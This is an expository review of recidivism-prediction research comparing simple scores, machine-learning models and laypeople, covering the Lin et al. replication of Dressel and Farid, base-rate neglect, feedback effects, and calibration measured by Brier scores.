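Comparing the winners with one another gives better evidence on complexity. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 of the winners' papers. Seventeen teams used decision-tree methods, ten used neural networks and seven used some form of regression, with many teams combining several methods. They found no best method and concluded that simpler models did practically as well as complex, finely tuned ones. Seven teams added outside data, mostly from the census, but the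 gains were too small to matter in practice.

One gap was less trivial than that conclusion implies. For men in the second year, the best prizewinner's error was 8.5 percent lower than the weakest prizewinner's, compared with only about 1 percent in the first year. White and colleagues calculate that if the better model had predicted every outcome correctly, a gap of 8.5 percent would mean the weaker one did no better than a coin toss for about 269 of some 4,700 men. They consider that too small to matter to practitioners, but concede that there is no accepted threshold. A parole office might reasonably decide that nearly 6 percent of its caseload does matter.

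The competition also could not show whether a few inputs would have been enough, because prizes depended only on error. Teams had no reason to leave variables out, and they commonly used dozens.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most recent direct comparison comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of 17,500 releases, with 43 facts about each person. They defined reoffending as a return to prison under a new sentence within five years, a much stricter standard than arrest. They trained a point system with whole-number weights and a set of boosted trees that an outside audit had recommended as RisCanvi's replacement.

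The point system and the boosted trees performed almost equally on 1,881 people released in 2019, with balanced accuracies of 70.0 and 70.7 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders whom a model classifies correctly. Singh and Castillo conclude that the results undermine the case for a complex replacement. However, their point system could use all 43 facts, so it is simple to read but not short.

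Studies that report impressive results for complex models often have methodological weaknesses. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of black-box models that predict violence, including violent reoffending. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but 31 of the studies had a high risk of bias and only three had tested a model on data from another place or period. The review's standard for such methods is more than 20 violent outcomes per input, but half of the 40 models had learned from fewer than ten, which makes overfitting a serious risk.

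The reviewers do not recommend any of the models for use. They advise reserving black-box models for large, complex datasets and using methods such as logistic regression for routine records. They cite a study of sexual reoffending in which a random forest did not outperform logistic regression, although it was unlikely to with only 46 reoffenders and 37 inputs.

The broader finding of the 2018 study has held up fairly well. On ordinary justice records, complex models predict little or no better than readable models given the same information. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (November 2026), a paper on modeling court cases, still cites the Florida and Kentucky findings for this point. It objects that all such studies reduce a case to one outcome, even though a defendant passes through a series of decisions that affect one another. Complex models may have more to offer in modeling that series.

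### Why simple models come close

A few facts account for most of the predictive accuracy. Kentucky's three-line score, which counts only arrests, ranks about 71 percent of pairs correctly, and adding everything else in the file raises that to 76 percent.

Most further inputs also overlap with those few. Someone with many arrests tends to have more convictions, more time in prison and a patchier work history, so each new fact partly repeats the others. Suppose a researcher has *k* inputs, each with a correlation of *r* with reoffending and of *ρ* with every other input. The best linear formula simply adds them up, and the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains is

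R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With *r* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, one input explains 9 percent of the variation, two explain 12 percent and ten explain 16 percent. No number of inputs can explain more than *r*²/*ρ*, or 18 percent. If the inputs were uncorrelated with each other, two would explain 18 percent.

Overlap also lets very different formulas give similar answers. Singh and Castillo collected 78 point systems of similar accuracy whose weights varied widely. Two chosen at random agreed on 91 percent of the people in the test, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. The systems mostly made mistakes about the same people, as one would expect if the missing information lay outside the records, in events such as a lost job or a chance meeting after release. Earlier studies of the COMPAS data found more disagreement between similar models, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

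Errors in the arrest records shrink any remaining advantage of complex models, and in small samples that advantage can be impossible to detect. In the Broward tests, a model's AUC typically varied by about 0.02 from one fifth of the data to the next, so an advantage of 0.01 would not show. In Kentucky, with over a hundred times as many records, the variation was about 0.004, and the small lead of boosted trees was clear.

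Yes-or-no accuracy is an even coarser measure. The Georgia baselines had different Brier scores, but none gave anyone a probability of 50 percent or more, so they all made the same yes-or-no prediction, that nobody would reoffend. In Catalonia, choosing by accuracy would even mean choosing the wrong tool. RisCanvi classified 71.5 percent of the people released in 2019 correctly, and the new point system only 64.6 percent. Yet RisCanvi missed 84 percent of the reoffenders, and always answering "no" would have been correct about 71 percent of the time. Some of RisCanvi's weakness may come from where officials set the cutoff rather than from how well it ranks people, but the published measures are not enough to tell.

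### Where more information helps

Adding inputs sometimes improves the ranking by a useful amount. In Kentucky, the AUC rose from 0.708 with the three-line score to 0.748 with additive stumps, which used 14 facts. Replacing the stumps with boosted trees added only 0.011. Most of the gain therefore came from using more information rather than from combining it in a more complicated way. The 2020 replication of the Dartmouth study likewise found that algorithms ranked people better with the richer LSI-R data.

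The limits of a short score are more serious when an agency wants to reduce the risk. A model that uses only age and convictions gives the same score to two 24-year-old men with three convictions each, even if one is addicted to opioids and the other is sober but out of work. The score doesn't show what might help either man, and it can fall only as they get older, whatever else they do.

The main argument for longer instruments is that they include dynamic factors, meaning ones that can change, such as employment, drug use and friends. A case manager can use these factors to choose a program, then repeat the assessment to see whether any have improved. RisCanvi has 23 dynamic factors, and prison staff use its results in planning rehabilitation as well as in parole cases. Singh and Castillo built their point system so that progress on any of these factors can never raise a person's score.

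The Georgia competition offers some support. In the first year, 70 percent of the teams that reported their most important variables listed prior felony arrests among the top five. In the second year none did, and 88 percent listed the share of days employed. White and colleagues conclude that changeable factors may be more useful than fixed ones over the longer run, and that agencies should reassess people during supervision. But the employment figures may contain information from after the forecast. A good predictor also doesn't have to be a cause. For example, the time between drug tests ranked high too, but it partly reflects how closely an officer was already watching someone, so testing people less often would not make them less likely to reoffend.

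Wang and colleagues are skeptical of dynamic factors, such as addiction, because their models used only fixed facts and still outperformed COMPAS, which uses both, and because every extra question is another chance for an entry error. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for prediction, though COMPAS was also at a disadvantage because it was built elsewhere. It doesn't address treatment planning, where assessors ask about addiction to find out who needs help with it.

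That purpose depends on staff repeating the assessment, which they often fail to do. Staff in Catalonia's prisons are supposed to complete RisCanvi every six months, but for most prisoners the gaps are longer, and complete evaluations are reliably available only near the end of a prison sentence. A long questionnaire that staff fill in once cannot track change any better than a short one. At a bail hearing, nobody is planning treatment, so the extra questions are justified only if they improve prediction.

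## Feedback, base rates and added information in the 2020 replication

In their September 2018 rejoinder, Holsinger and colleagues accused Dressel and Farid of having "loaded the deck" for laypeople. The participants saw only facts that predict reoffending, got feedback after every answer, could earn a bonus for accuracy, and had chosen the task themselves, perhaps because the subject interested them. Lin and colleagues tested the effects of information and feedback in experiments published in February 2020.

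### Evidence and conjecture in the rejoinder

Nobody disputes that the study was designed this way. In 2018, people disagreed about whether the design had made the participants more accurate, and the critics had better support for some of their complaints than for others.

Holsinger and colleagues had the most support for their complaint about the information given to participants. Citing a 2011 article by Jennifer Skeem and John Monahan, they point to a large body of research in which people predicted violence much better when they used a checklist of relevant risk factors. A description with seven relevant facts is effectively such a checklist. But the critics could only guess how these participants would have used a fuller file. They suggest "wildly different predictions" if the descriptions had also mentioned details such as stress, finances or a victim's statement. Their list of possible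 additions also includes employment, friends and substance abuse, which the LSI-R counts as risk factors, so a fuller description might also have improved the predictions.

People learn from feedback, but nobody knew how much these participants had learned from it. The critics predicted that people would probably have been "much less accurate" without it. They also wrote that the procedure had in essence "overfitted" the participants to the data. This is mistaken, because the participants answered each case before seeing its outcome, so they never had to predict a case they had already learned from. Their real advantage was that the feedback came from the same county as the next case, much like the local data that helped the two-feature model.

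The complaints about money and expertise are conjecture. The critics had no information about the participants' backgrounds, and their evidence that someone could have looked up the answers is a picture of Google results for "Best Predictors of Recidivism". Lin and colleagues tested neither idea. They also paid up to $5 for accuracy and advertised a study on "predicting criminal behavior", so people interested in crime could have signed up for the new experiments too.

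The replication was not wholly independent of the critics. Skeem, one of its four authors, had reviewed earlier versions of the rejoinder and suggested revisions. Two of the replication's datasets came from earlier studies by Christopher Lowenkamp, Edward Latessa and Anthony Flores, who all co-wrote the rejoinder. Lin and colleagues published their code and enough data for outsiders to rerun the analysis, but for privacy reasons they share the original LSI-R records only on request.

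### Twelve versions of the task

The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and asked each to judge 50 people. After excluding the 29 percent of workers who failed at least one of two attention checks, they had 32,250 answers from 645 participants. They drew the cases from four datasets.

| Dataset | People | What counts as reoffending | Base rate | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, any arrest | 1,000 defendants in Broward County | New arrest | 48% | Short |
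| COMPAS, violent arrest | The same 1,000 | New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | Short |
| LSI-R, midwestern state | 311 under correctional supervision | New arrest | 29% | Short or enriched |
| LSI-R, southwestern state | 1,954 on probation | Return to prison or jail | 9% | Short or enriched |

The study randomly assigned participants within each dataset to receive feedback or not and, in the LSI-R experiments, to read either short or enriched descriptions. This produced 12 groups of 48 to 60 people. Apart from chance variation, differences between groups in the same dataset should therefore be due to the feedback or the descriptions. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable because the datasets differ in more than their base rates. The two COMPAS experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the base rate because they use the same defendants, but participants in each predicted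 a different kind of crime.

Lin and colleagues asked participants for a probability instead of the "yes" or "no" that Dressel and Farid had asked for. Participants first chose one of six ranges and then one of five values within it. The lowest range, labeled "almost certainly NOT arrested", covered risks of 1 to 16 percent and offered a choice of 2, 5, 8, 12 or 15 percent. The scale had no 50 percent option, so every answer also counted as a "yes" or a "no". The instructions repeatedly gave the base rate, so participants in the violent-arrest experiment could have known that only 11 percent of the defendants had a new violent arrest.

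The bonus worked differently too. Instead of a fixed sum for passing 65 percent, it depended on a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. For each case, a participant who stated probability *p* earned

score = 1 − (*Y* − *p*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. Honesty pays best under this rule. If a participant really believes that the risk is *q*, the score they can expect is

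1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the penalty for stating anything other than *q*. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent but says 40 percent to be safe loses 0.09 points on average. Participants who overstated risk therefore lost money, whether or not they realized it.

For comparison, the researchers evaluated COMPAS or the LSI-R on the same people and fitted logistic regressions to the facts that participants saw. In the COMPAS experiments, they fitted the regression to the other 6,214 defendants in ProPublica's file. Because the LSI-R datasets were smaller, they predicted each person's outcome with a model fitted to everyone else in the dataset. They also rounded the predictions of the tools and regressions to the 30 values available to participants.

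### The original defendants again

The two COMPAS experiments gave these accuracy rates. The "always no" row follows from the base rates.

| | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Always "no" | 52% | 89% |

The first column matches the main finding of 2018. Participants who received feedback were about as accurate as COMPAS, even though they gave probabilities instead of the earlier yes-or-no answers.

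The 64 percent figure has a margin of error of at least 4 percentage points either way, because it is based on only 480 answers from 48 people. The participants' true accuracy could easily have been level with COMPAS or several points below it. In the feedback groups, Lin and colleagues counted only the last 10 of each participant's 50 answers, to measure accuracy after people had learned from the feedback. The 2018 average of 62.1 percent covered all 50 answers, so the new figure doesn't show that the new participants were better forecasters.

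This tie also differs from the one in the 2018 headlines, which came from the pooled votes of 20 people. The replication's 64 percent is a figure for individuals. Each Broward defendant received only two or three answers per group on average, too few for a comparable vote.

Without feedback, individuals were right 62 percent of the time. According to the supplementary results of Lin and colleagues, the algorithms were significantly more accurate than participants without feedback in every dataset, including this one. So COMPAS predicted recidivism among the original defendants more accurately than these participants did, but by only three percentage points, about the same as its lead over the average individual in 2018.

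The critics' prediction of "much less accurate" answers was therefore wrong for the data they were writing about. In a larger experiment, Mallari and colleagues showed the same 1,000 defendants to 400 people without feedback or race labels, and their average accuracy was 62.5 percent. The average had been 61.7 percent in the group's separate repeat of the 2018 study, which gave feedback. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and pay differed slightly, but a large benefit from feedback would probably have been visible.

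Even so, *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of research on judicial decisions, calls the participants' good performance in 2018 "likely an artefact of study design" and attributes it to the feedback. It says that human accuracy was considerably poorer in studies without immediate feedback, citing the replication and *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data* (Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues, 2021), a crowdsourced survey that also used short case descriptions. This is only partly true of the replication. Without feedback, accuracy fell sharply when participants had to predict violent arrests, but it fell by only two points on the question that Dressel and Farid had asked.

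### When few people reoffend

In the second column of the table, participants without feedback were right about violent arrests 60 percent of the time, against 89 percent for COMPAS. As the last row shows, always answering "no" is also right 89 percent of the time, because the base rate is 11 percent. COMPAS and the regression did about as well as that and no better, which suggests that few of their predicted probabilities were above 50 percent.

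Lin made the same point in Yale Scientific's *An Algorithmic Jury*. The article adds that the algorithm still outscored the participants, with 67 percent, on a measure that allows for the base rate, presumably the AUC. A figure of 0.67 means that COMPAS has some ability to identify people who will be arrested for violence, but far less than "89 percent accurate" suggests.

The participants' low score does reflect a real mistake, because they could have scored 89% by answering "no" for every defendant. They were wrong about 40 of every 100 defendants. Only 11 of every 100 were arrested for a violent crime, so at most 11 of the errors were missed offenders and at least 29 were false alarms. Participants therefore predicted a violent arrest for between 29 and 51 of every 100 defendants, roughly three to five times the actual number.

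Lin and colleagues explain this as base rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by its details while giving too little weight to how common the outcome is. A young man with four prior arrests may seem likely to be arrested again, and about as likely to be arrested for a violent crime, although violent arrests are far less common.

A rough calculation fits this explanation. For any forecaster,

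accuracy = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate) + base rate × (1 − false negative rate)

In the experiment by Mallari and colleagues, participants who predicted arrests of any kind without feedback had a false positive rate of 42.5 percent and a false negative rate of 32 percent. Those error rates give an accuracy of about 63 percent when the base rate is 48 percent, and 59 percent when it is 11 percent. The second figure is almost exactly what participants in the replication scored on violent arrests, so they may have answered the question about violence much as other people answer the question about any arrest.

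The participants' accuracy hardly differed between the two questions, at 62 and 60 percent. The tools' accuracy rose from 65 to 89 percent because "no" was much more often correct on the second question. Most of the 29-point gap on that question therefore comes from how often people said "yes", so the gap is a poor measure of how well they could tell one defendant from another.

The scale may have pushed the stated probabilities even higher. A risk of 11 percent belongs in the lowest of the six ranges, labeled "almost certainly NOT arrested", and a participant might hesitate to put most of the defendants there. But this hesitation doesn't explain why so many of the probabilities were over 50 percent.

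Participants also overestimated risk in both LSI-R datasets, where always answering "no" would be right 71 and 91 percent of the time. With or without feedback, they were less accurate on these datasets than the LSI-R and the regressions. Some of the overestimation could be due to the length of follow-up. The paper describes the participants' task as estimating the chance of rearrest within two years, but the minimum follow-up in the LSI-R studies was one year. If participants were thinking of two years, some correct predictions of rearrest would have been scored as wrong because the arrests came after the records ended.

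None of the 645 participants beat the existing tools by a statistically significant margin, according to the supplementary results of Lin and colleagues. But each participant gave only 50 answers, so only a large lead could be significant. A participant judging the original question would have needed to be right about 80 percent of the time to beat COMPAS significantly. For violent arrests, a participant would have had to identify at least four of the five or six offenders in a typical set without a false alarm. The result makes it unlikely that many participants were exceptional forecasters, but the test would have missed someone a few points better than COMPAS.

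### What participants learned from feedback

Participants who received feedback predicted violent arrests with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for those who did not. Both groups had read the same base rate equally often, so the difference came from learning whether their predictions were right.

The rough error rates above show how this could happen. After 40 cases, a participant with those error rates would have predicted about 18 violent arrests and been told that about 15 of those predictions were wrong. Of the 22 "no" answers, only one or two would have been wrong. A participant could learn from this to answer "no" more often without understanding criminal behavior. Lin and colleagues found that people who received feedback became less likely to predict reoffending, and a chart of their accuracy over time shows the largest gains in the groups with low base rates.

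The researchers call such a task a "kind" learning environment, a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth and colleagues for one in which people see the results of their judgments quickly and reliably. Most criminal justice decisions take place in a "wicked" environment, where people learn the outcome late or never. A judge who sets bail today may not hear for two years whether the defendant was arrested again, and Lin told Yale Scientific that judges usually never find out.

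On the original question, participants had much less to gain from learning the base rate. Without feedback, participants in the study by Mallari and colleagues predicted a new crime for 54.7 percent of the defendants, when 48 percent had reoffended. The error rates in the group's repeat with feedback imply that participants predicted one for about 52 percent. People with feedback therefore said "yes" a little less often here too, but when nearly half the defendants reoffend, saying "yes" less often removes some false alarms and adds about as many missed offenders, so accuracy stays roughly the same.

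This explains why feedback mattered so much in one experiment and so little in the other. It also suggests that participants mainly learned how common reoffending was, and perhaps little about which people were likely to reoffend. The replication can't settle the second point because Lin and colleagues calculated the AUC only for participants without feedback. They left out those with feedback because these participants kept shifting their estimates. A participant might rate one defendant at 60 percent early on, then learn to be less pessimistic and rate a riskier defendant at 40 percent. The ranking would be wrong even though the participant's judgment had improved.

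Even after 40 rounds, participants scored six points lower than they would have by answering "no" every time. They may have kept looking for the exceptions, which the task seemed to require.

Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could create a kinder learning environment by having judges record their risk estimates and then showing them what happened. A judge might discover that most of the people they had considered high-risk were never arrested again. This could correct a habit of overestimating risk, but the researchers expect that it would be harder to improve how well judges rank people by risk. A court would also learn only about the defendants it had released.

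### Ten more facts

The researchers used the LSI-R datasets to test the complaint about information. They wrote sentences for a low, medium and high score on each of the instrument's ten groups of risk factors. The sentence for a low criminal history score, for example, said that the person "has never been convicted of a prior offense." An enriched description gave the person's age and sex, followed by one sentence for each group in random order.

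The paper's introduction describes the enriched descriptions as the five risk factors it counts in the 2018 study's descriptions plus ten more. But according to the methods section, the short LSI-R descriptions contained only age, sex and number of past arrests, because the data had no current charge. The enriched ones gave criminal history as a sentence, apparently without the number of arrests. Participants who saw them therefore gained facts about work, education and drugs but may have lost the exact number of arrests, which is a strong predictor.

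Enriched descriptions made almost no difference to yes-or-no accuracy, either for the participants or for the regressions. But according to the supplementary results of Lin and colleagues, in both datasets the regressions ranked people significantly better, as measured by AUC, when given the enriched descriptions, and the participants did not.

The researchers also considered how a risk ranking could help a probation office that can closely supervise half its caseload and wants to include as many future reoffenders as possible. The figures below show the percentage of all reoffenders who fell in the riskier half when the rankings used enriched descriptions and no feedback. A random half would contain 50 percent of them.

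| Ranking by | LSI-R data, 9% base rate | LSI-R data, 29% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 66% |

In the dataset with the 9 percent base rate, about 176 of the 1,954 people on probation went back to prison or jail. The half that participants ranked as riskier would contain about 102 of them, compared with 130 for the LSI-R and 141 for the regression. That is a large difference for an office deciding where to send its officers. In the other dataset, only about 90 people reoffended, and the participants and the LSI-R differed by four or five of them, which could be due to chance.

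The regression had an advantage over the LSI-R because the researchers had fitted it to the same population. Even without this advantage, the LSI-R did much better than participants on the larger dataset. It used more detailed information, with numerical scores where participants saw only three levels for each group of factors. But the regression used the same information as participants and ranked people most accurately, so the coarse levels can't be the main reason that participants did poorly.

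A better explanation is that each extra fact is weak on its own. Suppose each of ten problems, such as unemployment or heavy drinking, independently multiplies a person's odds of reoffending by 1.2. One problem raises a 5 percent risk to about 6 percent, a change nobody could notice from reading 50 descriptions. All ten multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the risk to about 25 percent. A regression adds up these small effects in the same way for every person, while someone reading ten sentences is more likely to focus on one or two, perhaps different ones each time.

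The example also shows why yes-or-no accuracy didn't improve. People with 5 percent and 25 percent risks both get a "no", even though the regression usefully distinguishes between them.

Legal professionals may also rely on only a few facts. *Man and machine* describes an experiment on bail decisions in which a simple two-factor rule best fit the decisions of three quarters of the participants.

Participants did about as well with the longer descriptions as with the short ones, which was better than the researchers had expected. Goel told Scientific American that he had suspected the additional data would distract people, because "It's hard to incorporate all of these things in a reasonable way."

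With short descriptions, participants came close to the algorithms at ranking people by risk. Lin and colleagues call the two "largely interchangeable" in that setting, even when participants had no feedback. In the supplementary results, the algorithms had the higher AUC in nearly every comparison and found more reoffenders in the riskier half in all of them, though the differences were not always significant. These gaps were narrower than with enriched descriptions. The new data therefore support this part of the 2018 finding, that a careful layperson ranks people nearly as well as a formula does when age and past arrests are most of the available information.

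### The reply from Dressel and Farid

Dressel and Farid disputed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. Dressel told Scientific American that workers on Mechanical Turk may know nothing about the criminal justice system, while the people who make these predictions in real life do. Farid said the new team had taken the feedback "a little too literally", because judges, prosecutors, parole boards and probation officers accumulate a lot of information about people over the years. On this view, the 50 rounds of feedback stood in for years of professional experience.

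Holsinger and colleagues had made almost the same comparison in criticizing the study, objecting that the feedback gave each participant years of "experience". Both sides agreed that feedback could substitute for experience, but they disagreed about whether real decision-makers have that kind of experience.

Farid is right that a layperson with no feedback is a poor model of a judge. A judge with ten years in bail court has probably noticed that most defendants don't go on to commit a violent crime, so judges might score well above the 60 percent in the violent-arrest experiment. But experience corrects judges' estimates only if they see the outcomes, and they see a skewed selection of them. Defendants who are arrested again may come back to the same courthouse, while judges don't see the ones who stay out of trouble again. A judge who learned from that selection could come to overestimate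 risk even more than the participants did.

The reply also doesn't address the results for enriched descriptions. Participants had no feedback when they judged those descriptions, but knowing the base rate wouldn't have improved their rankings much, since lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. To close that gap, people would have to learn from experience how much weight to give each of a dozen facts.

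Science News' *AI can predict which criminals may break laws again better than humans* reports that Farid was not surprised that algorithms did better than people when the people had no feedback and more facts to consider. But he argued that such predictions shouldn't determine who goes free. "Eighty percent accuracy might sound good," as the article puts his view, but it means being wrong about one person in five. He suggested giving more weight to other questions, such as how likely someone is to find a job or jump bail. Judging who will jump bail also requires a prediction, and courts would need to know how accurately anyone can make it.

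In Yale Scientific, Dressel praised a New York reform that let most people charged with nonviolent crimes await trial at home without bail, whatever their predicted risk. She said that pretrial decisions "shouldn't be based on someone's risk." Her argument is about what justice requires before a trial, so better predictions would not settle it. Lin thought that risk scores could serve as one aid among several, partly because people are inconsistent, and that judges should weigh other factors in making the final decision.

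### Laypeople, clean facts and four datasets

The replication has limits, some of which make the algorithms look better than they might in court. All 645 participants were online workers, so the experiments show what untrained people do with written descriptions. The participants also worked alone, as judges usually do but parole boards do not, and a group might have ranked people better than its members did.

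The effect of the base rate is also harder to isolate than the effects of feedback and information, because participants were not randomly assigned to a high or low base rate. Violent arrests may simply be harder to predict than arrests in general. The southwestern dataset has the lowest base rate, but it also uses a different outcome, return to custody, which depends on the decisions of courts and probation officers as well as the person's behavior. The midwestern dataset includes only 311 people.

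Other features of the design probably made the participants look more accurate than they would be in real cases. Every sentence in the enriched descriptions concerned a factor that the LSI-R uses to predict reoffending, and the sentences never contradicted one another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they, like Dressel and Farid, were therefore testing structured human judgment, which earlier research had found to be more accurate than unstructured judgment. *Man and machine* quotes a description of such predictions as "boosted". A real file may include a police report, a victim's account of the crime and a lawyer's plea for leniency, and the defendant may be present and look sorry or bored.

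Lin and colleagues hoped that later studies would add irrelevant and distracting material of this kind. Monahan, who had worked with one of them, told Scientific American that he could not see how judges who face so many possible risk factors and get no feedback could match a statistical tool. He may well be right, but there is reason for some caution, because the researchers had also expected the longer descriptions to cause people problems, and participants did about as well with them as with the short ones.

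## Yes-or-no accuracy and the quality of probabilities

Dressel and Farid asked for a yes-or-no prediction of whether each defendant would be arrested again, and counted the correct answers. A forecaster who puts a defendant's risk at 51 percent and one who puts it at 95 percent both answer "yes", and both are counted as correct if the police arrest the defendant again. Bansak objected that statistical models can also produce reliable probabilities, an advantage that this scoring does not measure.

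### Why one cutoff does not suit every decision

Suppose a judge must detain or release a defendant whose chance of reoffending is *p*. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble does an amount of harm *D*, and releasing someone who reoffends does an amount of harm *R*. Detention does less harm on average when

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*)

If wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally harmful, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 50 percent. A judge who considers wrongful detention three times as bad should detain only people whose risk is above 75 percent. For a mild measure, such as a weekly phone call from a probation officer, choosing the wrong person does little harm, and a threshold of 10 percent might be sensible. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) points out that any cutoff implies a view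 of how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody has stated it.

The law suggests where the threshold for detention might lie. The federal Bail Reform Act requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) cites a 1982 survey in which federal judges on average equated that standard with a probability of about 75 percent, and "more likely than not" with about 55 percent. This is only an analogy, since courts don't usually express dangerousness as a probability. But the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whom Pollanen also cites, weighed the costs and benefits of detention and likewise concluded that it requires a risk well above 50 percent.

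Bansak adds that a court often has more than two options, such as jail, supervised release and unconditional release, so it may need several thresholds. Two defendants with the same chance of reoffending may also call for different decisions if the likely offense is shoplifting for one and violence for the other.

Some decisions need only a ranking. A probation office can correctly choose which half of its caseload to supervise closely even if every stated probability is twice as high as it should be. A judge deciding about a single defendant can't rely on a ranking, because the question is whether that person's risk is high enough.

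### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities are useful for such decisions only if they are calibrated. For example, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk should reoffend. If 50 percent of them do, a judge who relies on the forecasts may release people whose actual risk is above the judge's threshold for detention.

Yes-or-no accuracy doesn't measure calibration, and neither does the AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show that halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, even though a person with an 80 percent risk would then appear to have a 40 percent risk.

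The Brier score, which the Georgia forecasting competition used, does take calibration into account. For *n* defendants, it is

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the stated probability for defendant *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that person reoffended and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose 18 of 20 participants say "yes" about a defendant who does not reoffend. Read as a probability, the vote is 0.9, and it adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum. A model that said 0.6 was also wrong by the yes-or-no standard, but it adds only 0.36. If the defendant had reoffended, the crowd would have added 0.01 and the model 0.16. The crowd's bolder forecast therefore gains 0.15 when it is right and loses 0.45 when it is wrong, so it pays only if more than three quarters of such defendants reoffend.

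The arithmetic behind the bonus in the 2020 replication also applies to groups. If a forecaster says *p* about a group in which a share *q* reoffends, the average score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster knows the group's true rate, and the second is the penalty for poor calibration. If a forecaster gives each person in a group a 90 percent chance of reoffending and 70 percent do, the score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as for answering 50 percent every time. So a forecaster who correctly identifies a high-risk group but exaggerates its risk can score no better than one who gives an uninformative answer.

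A good Brier score requires forecasts that state the risk correctly and also separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people. A forecast of 48 percent for each of the 1,000 Broward defendants would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but it would score almost 0.25 and would not help a judge see who is riskier.

### The 2018 votes read as probabilities

For each defendant, Bansak used the share of the 20 participants who answered "yes" as the crowd's probability of recidivism. He compared these probabilities with those from a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees, both of which used the same seven facts.

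Bansak fitted and tested each model 1,000 times in each of two ways to see how much the results depended on chance. The first way treated ProPublica's 7,214 defendants as the whole population. Each run tested the model on 1,000 defendants drawn at random and fitted it to the other 6,214, so the results varied with which defendants were in the test. In the second way, every run tested the model on the 1,000 defendants whom the participants had judged. The model was fitted each time to a new random sample, drawn with replacement, from the other 6,214, so the results varied only with the cases used to fit the model.

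The ranges below are 95 percent intervals.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes, race not shown | 67.0% | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| Pooled votes, race shown | 66.5% | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| Logistic regression, random test groups | 65.0–70.3% | 0.694–0.751 | 0.203–0.222 |
| Boosted trees, random test groups | 65.7–71.0% | 0.705–0.764 | 0.196–0.217 |
| Logistic regression, original 1,000 | 67.2–69.4% | 0.735–0.742 | 0.209–0.211 |
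| Boosted trees, original 1,000 | 67.2–69.7% | 0.730–0.748 | 0.203–0.210 |

The crowd's accuracy and AUC fall within the models' ranges for random test groups but below their ranges for the original 1,000 defendants. Bansak fairly calls this limited and perhaps inconclusive evidence in the models' favor. The crowd's accuracy is 0.2 percentage points, or two defendants, below the bottom of the range. The AUC gap of about 0.03 is more substantial, but the ranges for the original 1,000 are narrow partly because they don't account for chance in which defendants were in the test.

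The Brier scores differ more clearly. The crowd's score of 0.240 is worse than every score in both models' ranges under both methods. It is only 4 percent better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 percent, while the models are between 11 and 22 percent better. The models also did better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily, and in most of the comparisons when Bansak scored Black and white defendants separately.

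With a cutoff of 50 percent, the models wrongly flagged between 16 and 29 percent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with the crowd's 32 percent, but they generally missed more of those who did. In supplementary results, Bansak moved each model's cutoff until the two error rates were equal, and accuracy fell only modestly. A court could adjust a crowd's cutoff similarly, for instance by requiring 14 votes out of 20, but the votes would need to be well calibrated for the court to know what risk 14 votes represent.

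### Why the crowd looked overconfident

Bansak sorted the forecasts into ten groups, from 0–10 percent to 90–100 percent, and compared each group's average forecast with the share of defendants who reoffended. For the crowd, that share fell outside the boosted trees' 95 percent interval in five or six of the ten groups, depending on the method. The crowd also gave many more defendants forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent than the models did.

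Bansak describes this as a tendency toward overconfidence in the crowd, but the individual participants may not have been overconfident. If 20 people all correctly put a defendant's risk at 65 percent but have to answer "yes" or "no", all 20 say "yes", and the vote share is 100 percent. Over many such defendants, the crowd would score 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by putting every defendant's risk at 50 percent. Any one member who stated the 65 percent probability would score about 0.23. A vote share measures how much people agree, and people who read the same seven facts often agree even when those facts leave a lot of doubt.

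Dressel and Farid never presented the share of votes as a probability. Bansak acknowledges this, and also that one should not necessarily expect a crowd's votes to be calibrated. The Brier scores therefore show that a court could not use these votes directly as risk estimates. The scores are weaker evidence about how well laypeople judge risk, because the participants could not express doubt.

### Correcting the votes afterward

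A researcher could use past cases to correct the votes. If 70 percent of the defendants with 18 "yes" votes had reoffended, the next 18-vote defendant would get a forecast of 70 percent instead of 90, and the average score for that group would improve from 0.25 to 0.21. Statisticians call this recalibration and commonly do it for models too.

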